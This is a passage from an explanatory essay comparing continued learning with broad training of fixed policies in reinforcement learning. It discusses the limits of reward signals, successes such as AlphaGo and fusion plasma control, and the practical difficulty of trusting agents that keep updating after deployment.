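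These results show that continued learning can work at scale. Measuring its benefit would require comparing each system with a copy trained on the same signal and then frozen. The reward signal can also be an abstraction that leaves something out. If programmers accept both correct code and plausible but faulty code, a reward based on acceptance is the same for both, and the system cannot learn to distinguish them through further training on that reward.

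The opposing approach is to train an agent on such a wide range of situations that later ones are unlikely to differ much from those it has seen. Behdin and colleagues argue against relying on this, but they list impressive successes, including AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and agents that controlled high-altitude balloons and the plasma in fusion reactors. All of these used policies that stayed fixed after training. Robotics researchers similarly vary friction, mass and lighting in simulation so that a policy will also work on a real robot.

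Behdin and colleagues reply that these environments were stable or easy to simulate, or that the agents did not have to work for long. That is fair, but the theory supports broad training more than their reply suggests. Walsh and colleagues' result means that an abstraction learned from enough tasks will suit new tasks from the same distribution. An agent with memory can also learn during training to recognise which situation it is in, and can then adapt without changing its weights. But broad training can't prepare the agent for a distinction that was missing from every training task.

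The two approaches are compatible, since a broadly trained agent can go on learning. The main objection to letting it do so is practical. Engineers can deploy a frozen policy exactly as they tested it, but an agent that keeps learning may behave differently a month later. Lyft's researchers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and they ran extensive experiments before introducing theirs everywhere.
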